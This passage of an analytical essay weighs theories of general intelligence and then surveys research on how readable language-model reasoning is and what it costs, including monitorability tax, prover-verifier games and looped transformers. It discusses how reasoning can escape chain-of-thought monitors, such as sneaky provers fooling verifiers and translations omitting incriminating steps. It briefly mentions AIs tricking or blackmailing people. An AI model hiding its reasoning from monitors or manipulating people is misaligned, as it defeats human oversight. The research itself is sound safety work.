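Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). If people are more intelligent than apes overall, even young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. If people instead have a special talent for learning from each other, children should pull ahead on social tasks first.

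The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two quantities was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem, following their gaze, and working out what they were trying and failing to do. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

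On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. Differences between species accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in physical scores and 72 per cent of the variation in social scores. The chimpanzees did better than the children at some physical tasks, such as adding quantities and using a stick to reach a reward, but the children were better at tasks that required them to understand a cause before choosing.

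Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. The results are good evidence that children don't start out ahead at everything. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had been talking for only about a year. Ten-year-old children would do far better on the physical tasks than ten-year-old chimpanzees. The researchers chose such young children to test them before school could affect the results, so the study can't show how much of the later lead comes from being taught and how much from being better at learning.

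The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because every participant had to interact with a human experimenter. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this advantage, but they were still reading the gestures of another species, often through a mesh. A fairer comparison might include tasks in which children read the gestures of a chimpanzee.

Other researchers have since given the tests to many more animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and were surprised to find their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar finding. Perhaps general intelligence varies less between these species than people think, or perhaps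 the tasks are too easy or too crude to show the differences. If the tasks can't distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weaker evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

### Culture needs someone who can learn it

Supporters of the decisive view reply to Henrich that animals can't benefit from a culture they can't understand. Yudkowsky imagines linking chimpanzees' brains so they could transfer skills directly to each other. They would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If achievement is roughly individual ability multiplied by accumulated knowledge, neither achieves much without the other, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

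Social skills also can't fully explain what people do with their culture. A talent for following someone's gaze helps a child learn from a teacher, but it doesn't explain why the child can later learn plumbing, contract law or computer programming. Our ancestors did none of these things, so natural selection can't have prepared us for each of them separately. Some of the ability people use to learn them must be fairly general.

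More minds are not always a good substitute for a better one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the World, a team of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. It was only one game, and voting is a crude way to combine ideas, but a thousand average players would have had little chance against him however they organised themselves.

Advanced AI also looks important under the cultural explanation. If accumulated knowledge makes people powerful, a language model starts with a great deal of it, because it has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Copies of an AI could also share what they learn much more completely than people can. Yudkowsky compares them to thousands of Einsteins who can transfer whole skills to each other. He doubts that language provided most of the possible gains from sharing knowledge, since the printing press came much later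 and seems to have made an enormous difference. But the Industrial Revolution began about 300 years after printing reached Europe and had many other causes, so the printing press is weak evidence of how much an AI would gain from better sharing.

### Many small improvements

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson uses "intelligence" as a summary of how well a system does at many mental tasks, much as average income summarises what many people earn. A country gets richer because people make many separate improvements in farming, shipping, banking and so on, not because someone finds the secret of average income. Hanson expects AI to improve in much the same way.

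Suppose there are a thousand improvements to be found, each of which raises performance by 0.1 per cent. Together they multiply performance by

1.001^1000 ≈ 2.7

A company that finds ten small improvements to its AI gains only about 1 per cent in performance, so it will have to buy or copy most of the rest from other companies. But if a single change to how an AI learns would raise its performance by 50 per cent in every field, the company that found it would suddenly be far ahead. Yudkowsky thinks such changes exist, and Hanson thinks they are rare.

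Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson expects slow progress. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 1998 prediction that machine intelligence would lead the world economy to double every one to twelve months, rather than over decades as it does now. They disagree about whether one AI or one company could leave everyone else behind.

AI's recent history supports each side in part. Pachocki writes that by about 2017 OpenAI was getting steady gains from using more computing power on projects as different as self-play, robotics and language. He regards most of the new algorithms since then as discoveries made along the way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each skill needs its own improvements, because the same input improved many skills at once. But many companies can buy computing power, and it depends on chips, buildings and electricity from the rest of the economy, which fits Hanson's expectation that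 no one will get very far ahead on their own.

### A collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accepts that AI may surpass people at every task but denies that this requires a single, generally intelligent agent. He describes a growing collection of services that each do a limited task and then stop. One might design circuits, another translate documents, and a third check the circuit designs. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can learn to do anything, although no part of it pursues broad goals of its own.

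Using specialists works best when someone can divide a problem into parts beforehand. If a factory is losing money, the cause might be its machines, its contracts, its managers or some combination, and a specialist in each may find nothing wrong. Whoever coordinates the specialists has to know enough about all three to see how they interact. Drexler can treat coordination as another service, but it would have to be a very broad one.

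So far, developers have combined general and specialized approaches by training one broad model, then giving copies of it different tools and tasks. The copies behave somewhat like Drexler's services, because each has a limited job, but all rely on the same general training. Whether that arrangement lasts depends largely on how narrower systems compare in performance and cost.

### Whether the concept means anything

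Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless when it refers to an all-purpose power to solve problems. He makes an exception for the general factor in human test scores, which he compares to horsepower, a number that is useful for comparing cars but doesn't explain how an engine works. He defines intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in an environment, and argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expects gadgets to keep getting better, but doesn't expect an AI that can do everything.

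Some systems can handle many more goals and environments than others, and can learn to handle new ones faster, even though Pinker is right that no system could be good at reaching every goal in every environment. Pinker's definition of intelligence is very close to Yudkowsky's, which adds that a more intelligent system can reach its goals across a wider range of domains and with less computation.

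Goldfeder and colleagues accept that systems differ in this way, but they propose that researchers aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system would have this intelligence if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, since nobody could test it on every possible task.

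They also argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. A system with limited energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks share its limited internal capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded because its design and training were aimed at that one problem. They doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would do either as well as a specialist.

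Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than all others on every problem. The theorem gives equal weight to every mathematically possible problem, including an enormous number in which the data have no pattern. But real problems have a lot of structure, and similar neural networks have learned to find it in languages, molecules and photographs. The theorem rules out perfect generality, but a system could fall far short of that and still learn everything people care about.

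The argument about limited energy has a similar weakness, because it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. A student who knows calculus, for example, has an easier time learning physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, so how much the tasks help or interfere with each other has to be measured. Their own goal, a system that could quickly learn to beat people at any human task, also requires considerable breadth and is close to what many researchers already mean by general intelligence.

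### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but can do far more because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about how much power people give it. They also expect AI to affect the economy gradually, because companies, laws and habits take time to change.

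Yudkowsky instead thinks that the eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mainly because many discoveries had to come one after another, which took time. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. A computer can perform a very large number of successive steps in a short time. He estimates that people talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would have made about 10¹² remarks. A single processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ successive operations in a day.

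The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because one of those operations may be a single multiplication, while a remark can express a whole idea. Many discoveries also depend on experiments, which faster thinking alone doesn't speed up. A very fast AI might design a thousand new batteries in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build them and test how long they lasted. How much time an AI could save depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for physical results. Work in software and mathematics is mostly thinking.

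### What job performance can tell us

Employers have studied for decades how well tests of general mental ability predict job performance. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, on a scale where 0 means the tests are useless and 1 means they predict perfectly. That made the tests one of the best ways to choose staff. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, published by Paul Sackett and colleagues in 2022, lowered the estimate to 0.31.

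The difference comes mostly from a statistical correction. Employers can see how well people do a job only if they hire them. If they hire only high scorers, all their staff have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it does. Earlier researchers adjusted their results upwards to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that they had often adjusted too much, because many of the studies were of workers whose employers had not used the test to hire them.

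Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and someone scores higher than 84 per cent of people. She has about a 72 per cent chance of being better than average at the job if the correlation between the two is 0.51, and about a 63 per cent chance if it is 0.31. The test accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in performance in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second. The rest reflects things like experience, effort, personality, managers and luck, as well as errors in measuring performance.

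This is some evidence that intelligence is overrated as a way of telling people apart, but not that it matters little to doing the work. Nearly every applicant for an accountant's job can read, plan and learn new rules, so those abilities explain few of the differences between accountants. A chimpanzee would be hopeless at the job because it lacks them. The studies compare people, who differ little by the standards of the animal kingdom, so they can't predict what would happen if a mind differed from ours as much as ours differs from a chimpanzee's.

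The figures can't be applied directly to machines either. In people, a high score often goes with other useful things, such as a good education or the patience to sit through a long test. An AI could get the same score because it had trained on similar questions, and still lose track of a project after a day. Employers would need new studies to find out which tests predict how well an AI does a job. The human research suggests that they shouldn't expect any single score to be enough.

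### Surpassing people at enough things

Pachocki's position lies between the two camps. In *An Alien Mind* he takes very seriously the idea that AI will soon transform the world, but thinks it only has to surpass people at enough things to do so. He gives computer security as an example. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects them to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. They could do a lot of damage that way without a body. If they needed a person's help, he thinks some would find ways to bargain with, trick or blackmail people.

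How many abilities an AI needs depends on the task. Suppose a research project consists of ten kinds of work, done one after another, that each take equally long. An AI that can do nine of them instantly makes the project at most ten times faster, because the remaining one takes as long as before. If it can do only five, the project goes at most twice as fast. An attacker may need to find only one weakness in a network, while running a hospital requires almost everything to work. An AI with uneven abilities could therefore become dangerous well before it could replace a hospital's staff.

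The most important abilities may be the ones that help an AI acquire the rest. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an AI doesn't need to be better than people at everything to make itself better at everything. If it were very good at AI research, it could work on its own weaknesses. That is plausible for skills it can practise on a computer, but less so for skills that require long experience of the physical world or for which nobody has a good way to measure improvement.

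Pachocki also says that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics if it focused on this, but has decided that automating AI research is more urgent. So at least some improvements in skill don't come automatically with general progress, and a company can choose which ones to pursue. A model's results on mathematics tests may therefore be a poor guide to how good it is at AI research. He admits that as models overtake people in more ways, it is getting harder to know exactly how capable they are.

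### Words and predictions

Some of these disagreements are mostly about words, like the one Hassabis has with Goldfeder and colleagues over whether people are general. Much of Pinker's dispute with Yudkowsky is also about words, since their definitions are so close. Yudkowsky says that if a machine can do extraordinary things, it doesn't much matter whether we call it intelligent.

Other disagreements lead to different predictions. If one learning ability serves every field, making a model better at mathematics should often make it better at law or biology, even without extra training in those subjects. If capability is instead the sum of many specific improvements, training in one field should mostly improve performance in that field. Researchers can test this by training a model further in one field and measuring its performance in others.

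They also disagree about whether developers can remove a dangerous ability and keep the useful ones. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take* says they can't, and compares the attempt to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. It holds that any AI able to do brilliant engineering will also be able to plot and deceive. Drexler expects that a service could design a circuit without being able to do anything else. If he is right, governments could restrict a few dangerous services and leave the rest alone, whereas the essay's view implies that they would have to control the most capable systems as a whole.

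The all-or-nothing view also predicts a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would probably put one developer far ahead of the others. Hanson expects progress to be spread across many companies, even if it is very fast. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that the most adaptable systems will combine several kinds of model, and that no single design trained to predict the next token will be enough. So far, models based on next-token prediction have become useful for a much wider range of tasks than most specialists expected, but this happened over several years and at more than one company.

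The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is the hardest to test in a laboratory, because it concerns what happens after a capable system exists. Suppose an AI became better than any human chemist. If intelligence quickly turns into power, new drugs and materials should reach people much sooner. If tools and institutions matter more, promising designs should multiply, but the number of finished products should hardly change for years, because manufacturing, regulatory review and trials in patients would take as long as they do now.

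## What readable reasoning costs language models

A laboratory can find out in weeks how much a language model loses when it has to reason readably, whereas it would take years to find out how many new drugs a superhuman chemist could bring to patients. Some researchers reward a model for readable reasoning during training and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without that reward. Others take a finished model whose reasoning is hard to read and block the habits that make it so. Blocking can exaggerate the loss because the model gets no chance to adapt, just as a right-handed person with a broken arm writes much worse with the left hand than someone who has used it since childhood.

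### A reward for keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning. Its researchers skipped the usual step of first training the model on worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. They rewarded the model, called R1-Zero, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate sections, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

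R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. The model's chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training it often wrote "wait" before going back over a step. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the pretraining text, most of which was in those two languages.

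R1-Zero was free to reason in any way, and it got better partly by checking its work, as mathematics teachers advise. This is only weak evidence that the best methods are human ones, because its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

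The company added this fraction to the rest of the reward. If a right answer is worth 1 point, and the reward for format is ignored, a right answer reasoned entirely in English earns 2 points, a right answer with a tenth of the words in its reasoning in Chinese earns 1.9, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1.

On questions that the model can already answer, DeepSeek's training method penalizes a few Chinese words as strongly as it penalizes wrong answers elsewhere. The method samples 16 answers to each question and grades each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If eight answers are right and earn 2 points, and eight are wrong and earn 1, the right ones get a grade of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all 16 are right, but eight earn only 1.9 because they include some Chinese words, the grades are again +1 and −1, even though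 the difference in reward is a tenth as large.

To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), both with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with the reward kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. Guo and colleagues show the drop in coding performance only on a graph and describe it as slight, without giving a number. This is the cleanest experiment of its kind because only the reward differed.

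The scores of the full-sized models are harder to interpret. R1 started again from the same pretrained model as R1-Zero. DeepSeek first showed it a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with the language reward, and finally trained it on a much broader mix of tasks. The scores are percentages:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
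|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 beat R1-Zero at programming but scored 9 points lower on the Chinese olympiad. We can't tell how much of either difference comes from readability, because R1 also trained on about 800,000 further examples, from computer code to creative writing. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the 1.9-point difference there amounts to less than one question. The table shows that a model could score well while keeping mostly to one language, and DeepSeek evidently thought the loss small enough to accept in its main product.

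### Thinking in two languages

Restricting a model to one language would hurt its performance more if switching languages helped it reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model that works well in Chinese and English. When they gave it 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, it switched languages on 77.4 per cent of them, averaging about seven switches per problem.

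Blocking the model from writing English lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance. Some of the language switches had an obvious purpose. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while the two Chinese expressions for it take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English names for theorems and methods. At other times it changed language completely when it got stuck, which often didn't lead to a solution.

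On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the model instead did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues think most questions of this kind in its training data were in Chinese, and that it reasoned about them better in that language but still habitually switched to English. They also trained a small program to predict whether a switch would help, and using it to control the switching raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. Reinforcement learning had therefore left the model making both useful and harmful switches.

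The 5.6-point loss came from forcing an already trained model to reason only in Chinese. When Li and colleagues gave it the same 500 problems in English, it used Chinese on only three of them (0.6 per cent), and its overall accuracy was about the same. Requiring it to reason in English would therefore have changed almost nothing. A bilingual mathematician could also follow reasoning that mixes Chinese and English, so the experiment tested a much narrower rule than "reason like a human".

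Li and colleagues also looked at why training leads models to mix languages. In a smaller model, mixed-language answers to a question were right more often than single-language ones, so reinforcement learning made mixing more common. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, although they usually give the final answer in the user's language. Both findings suggest that mixing helps, but harder problems also lead to longer chains of thought, which contain more switches, so some of the mixing may be a symptom of prolonged difficulty.

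The amount of mixing also depends on how researchers run a model. Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9 per cent of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1 per cent, although DeepSeek had trained R1 not to. They suspect R1 switched so often because they always took the model's most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled with some randomness.

### Text that nobody can follow

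Some chains of thought are much harder to read than a mixture of two languages. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used an AI judge to check the reasoning of 14 models for meaningless text. Many of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a clear answer. Their reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

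Jose then tested whether the illegible passages mattered. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. But when he had a model answer the same question many times, its more legible attempts were just as likely to be right as its less legible ones.

Removing the strange passages hurt the model's performance, so they probably weren't just noise. But stranger attempts didn't succeed more often, as they should have if the strange wording helped the model think. Both results make sense if the passages contain intermediate results that the model needs but could have written clearly.

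That is probably the best interpretation, though there is little evidence for it. Removing passages also leaves a model with a chain of thought full of gaps, unlike anything in its training, and this could lower its score even if the missing text contributed nothing. The 53 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much capability a model would lose by reasoning readably. A model that had learned to write those passages clearly would still have their contents. DeepSeek's small experiment, in which a model did learn to write more readably, found a far smaller loss.

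Other research suggests that illegible text is rarely necessary. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* used an AI judge to score five models' reasoning on very hard questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. Average legibility ranged from 97.3 per cent for Qwen3 235B to 99.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and R1 scored 99.2 per cent. The judge marked text down mostly for being repetitive or convoluted, and found no sign of a private language.

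The researchers scored only reasoning that led to a right answer, so models may have written much less readable text when they failed. An AI judge may also understand passages that would baffle a person. But these models solved very hard problems in text that was nearly all readable, which would be hard to explain if strange writing gave them a large advantage.

A text can also be easy to read and still leave out steps that a less able reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this with about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each chain and recorded how often those models reached the right answer. A chain scores well if the weaker models often reach the right answer after seeing only a small part of it.

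Across the 12 models, accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with this kind of helpfulness, so stronger models tended to explain less. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, also one of the more accurate models, ranked first. Because the models differ in size, design and training data, the correlation can't show that any of them would have lost accuracy by explaining more. Roytburg and colleagues point out that developers train models mainly to get answers right, so training does little to make a strong model write down steps that only a weaker reader would need.

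### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In 2024, before reasoning models became common, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured a downside of clear explanations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they called it a "legibility tax", a term they credit to their co-author Leike. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose a lot, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

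OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging a heavily trained model's solutions as when judging those of a less trained one. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct.

To keep the solutions clear, the team set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained in two roles, a helpful one that earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one that earned them for wrong solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions too, so the same tricks stopped working.

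After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's. But the helpful prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model rewarded for right answers alone. This is the largest loss in any of these experiments for a model trained to be readable, and parts of the design probably made it larger than necessary.

One problem was that a single model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, and suggested that learning to write wrong answers in the sneaky role might be the cause. The prover also had no private space to think, so it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text that it showed the verifier. People usually do these separately, as when a mathematician fills pages with false starts before writing a tidy proof.

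In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver model only to get right answers. They then train a separate translator model to turn the solver's work into something a weaker system can check, while keeping the solver's answer. They report that this made solutions more legible without making the system less accurate. They judged the improvement in legibility by reading examples and haven't yet tested it on human checkers. They also think the missing chain of thought may have been a main cause of the earlier legibility tax.

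A translator solves only part of the problem, though. It produces a solution that people can check, perhaps with almost no loss in performance, and many customers need nothing more. But a safety team that wants to know whether a model considered cheating has to read the original reasoning. Nothing in this setup keeps that reasoning readable, and making it readable would still reduce performance. The translated version could even mislead the team if it leaves out an incriminating step.

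### Paying with more thinking

Kirchner's team gave up some accuracy for legibility. Making reasoning easier to monitor can also take more computation. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra thinking a smaller, easier-to-monitor model has to do to match a larger one.

The computation needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses. As a hypothetical example, suppose the larger model uses 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens, while the smaller one uses 25 billion and needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. Each of the smaller model's tokens takes a quarter as much computation, but it writes six times as many, so its answer takes 1.5 times as much computation. With that much computation, the larger model could write 1,500 tokens and would probably score a little higher. The developer can see the tax either as 50 per cent more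 computation for the same score or as a slightly lower score for the same computation.

The smaller model would probably have been cheaper to train, which offsets some of the tax. Whether that saving offsets all of the tax depends on how many questions people ask. The extra cost per answer soon outweighs the saving if a model answers billions of questions a day, but it might never do so for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

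The formula for the compute multiplier, 2^(d/k), can also turn a loss of accuracy into extra thinking tokens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that accuracy rises by k = 5 points with each doubling of tokens and that the constraint costs d = 2 points:

2^(2/5) ≈ 1.32

The model then needs about 32 per cent more thinking tokens. The number needed grows exponentially with the size of the loss. At the same rate, making up a loss of 5.6 points, like the one Li and colleagues found, would take about 2.2 times the original number of tokens, and making up a loss of 15 points would take 8 times the original number.

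The extra computation needed also depends heavily on the rate of 5 points per doubling, which may be too high. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when it answered each question 16 times and chose the most common answer. That is a gain of 8.8 points from four doublings of computation, or 2.2 points per doubling. At that rate, making up a 2-point loss would take almost 1.9 times as much computation. Longer thinking might work better or worse than repeated attempts.

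But if a model can't put a certain kind of solution into words at all, no amount of extra thinking will help. Estimating how many months of delay the extra computation would cause also requires assumptions about how quickly developers can get more computing power.

### When monitorability comes free

Readable reasoning sometimes seems to have no drawback. Several studies found that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and format can make reasoning easier to monitor, at least early on. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these.

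Many of the tests add a hint to a question. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 75 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

In the first 300 training steps, the score rose by 0.15 for models trained on all four subjects together, 0.17 for instruction-following alone and 0.06 for science alone. Xiong and colleagues measured these gains to the highest score in those 300 steps, which makes them look slightly larger than they were, because random fluctuations can only raise a maximum. Over the next 500 steps, the score rose another 0.09 for models trained on all subjects but fell slightly for those trained on mathematics alone.

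Adding instruction-following to the training mixture raised both models' peak scores, from 0.54 to 0.63 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the smaller one. Training took the same number of steps with either mixture, and both mixtures generally made the models more capable. At least for these models, a developer might make reasoning easier to monitor just by choosing the training data well.

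Training doesn't always make reasoning easier to monitor, however. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning harder to monitor on coding questions and on a test of whether a model hides what it can do. Training on instruction-following alone improved monitorability but didn't generally improve capability. Letting models write longer chains of thought during training could improve their performance but reduce the gain in monitorability. The most effective recipe, which added instruction-following after all the other training, didn't require a reward designed for monitorability, but it took 1,200 steps instead of 800.

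The scores may also overstate the improvement. Xiong and colleagues traced it mainly to the models giving more predictable answers and paying more attention to the question. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model might become easier to catch because it mentions hints more often, while still doing much of its deciding outside the written reasoning.

These findings are compatible with the monitorability tax because OpenAI compared models of different sizes that thought for different lengths of time, while Xiong and colleagues followed the same models through training. A developer could first make the improvement that comes without the tax, then accept the tax only for further gains.

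### From small models to the frontier

Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's best. DeepSeek tested its language reward on a model with about a hundredth as many parameters as R1. It isn't clear whether a readability requirement would hold larger models back more or less. A larger model can express the same idea in more ways, so a rule about wording should be easier for it to follow. But it can also do more computation between written words, so it has less need to write down its steps, and requiring it to do so would hold it back more.

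The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters at least as much as model size. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero would have cost about $200,000 at GPU rental prices, far less than leading companies now spend. If models learn readable habits in pretraining and gradually lose them during reinforcement learning, an experiment with a few hundred training steps could miss most of the effect. The gap between the best readable method and the best unreadable one could then be much larger in frontier models than in any published test.

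The largest models appear to be getting harder to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. This fits the idea that reasoning becomes less readable as models become more capable. But none of these reports compares a model with a more readable version of itself, so they don't show how much capability the companies would have had to give up to avoid the decline.

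A small disadvantage may be enough to make a company give up readable reasoning when its rivals don't have to accept the same one. Davies and Bearman think most leading developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to accept the disadvantage without some assurance that the others will too. OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra, drew a lot of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

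## What language models gain by reasoning without words

OpenAI's rivals have little reason to copy Astra unless silent reasoning makes a model more capable or cheaper to run. Counting how many steps in a row a model can take with and without writing helps show why it might.

### Counting the steps

A tiny hypothetical model has four layers, each able to do one step of arithmetic. It has to start from 3 and apply the rule "double the number and subtract 1" twelve times. Each result depends on the one before, so the model can't do the twelve steps at the same time.

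Its first pass through the four layers takes it from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and then 33. If it has to answer at this point, it can only guess. But if it writes down "33", that number goes back in at the first layer, and a second pass takes it to 513. It writes that down too, and a third pass takes it to 8,193, which is the answer. In general, the longest run of steps available to a model with L layers that makes T passes is

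T × L

A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because a model processes all the words of a question in parallel. Adding 10,000 words of background leads to many more calculations, but the model still does the same number in a row. Korbak and colleagues expect that an AI able to do severe harm, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably rely on complex planning, which takes many steps in a row.

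Real models are more complicated than the example. A layer does many calculations at once, a hard step may take several layers, and some layers mostly turn words into concepts or concepts back into words. A model may also know a shortcut. Applying the rule n times to 3 always gives 2^(n+1) + 1, so a model that knew this formula could calculate 2¹³ + 1 = 8,193 without going through the twelve steps. Knowledge can therefore make up for a lack of depth, and a model can get better at answering without writing out steps even if it has no more layers than before.

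### What a loop adds

Recurrent depth raises the number of steps in each pass. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that goes through its middle two layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Its depth is

1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8

In the arithmetic task, this model reaches 513 on its first pass and 8,193 on its second. It needs to write one intermediate result instead of two, and 33 never appears in its chain of thought.

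The task suits looping unusually well because every step is the same. A repeated layer can only apply what it already contains, whereas a new layer has its own parameters and can learn facts and methods that the other layers lack. If the seventh step required a fact about contract law that the model had never learned, more loops would not supply it. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), one of several experiments that Raschka describes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found that repeating layers barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its results on mathematics problems with several steps.

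Looping also uses a lot of computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, passes its vectors through the same 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers, but the model stores only half as many layer parameters. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model a little more, but not enough to justify the extra computation, and that extra passes made training slower and less stable.

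The extra computation matters because a developer could use it for a longer chain of thought instead. Suppose a model can make 60,000 layer passes per answer. With 100 layers, it can write 600 tokens, or 300 if it goes through those layers twice per token. The longest run of steps is 60,000 in both cases, so at equal compute the loop doesn't lengthen that run and only halves the number of times the model has to write a token.

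The benefit then depends on how much computation the model uses each time it stops to write a word. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass uses 20 layers to read the last word and choose the next. The model without loops has 600 × 80 = 48,000 steps left for the problem, and the looped one has 300 × 180 = 54,000, or 12.5 per cent more. Doubling the depth again gives 150 × 380 = 57,000, a further gain of only 5.6 per cent. However many loops the developer adds, the total can't exceed 60,000. Loops help more when a model has to answer immediately, because it then has no written steps to give up.

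### A model that can loop as long as its user likes

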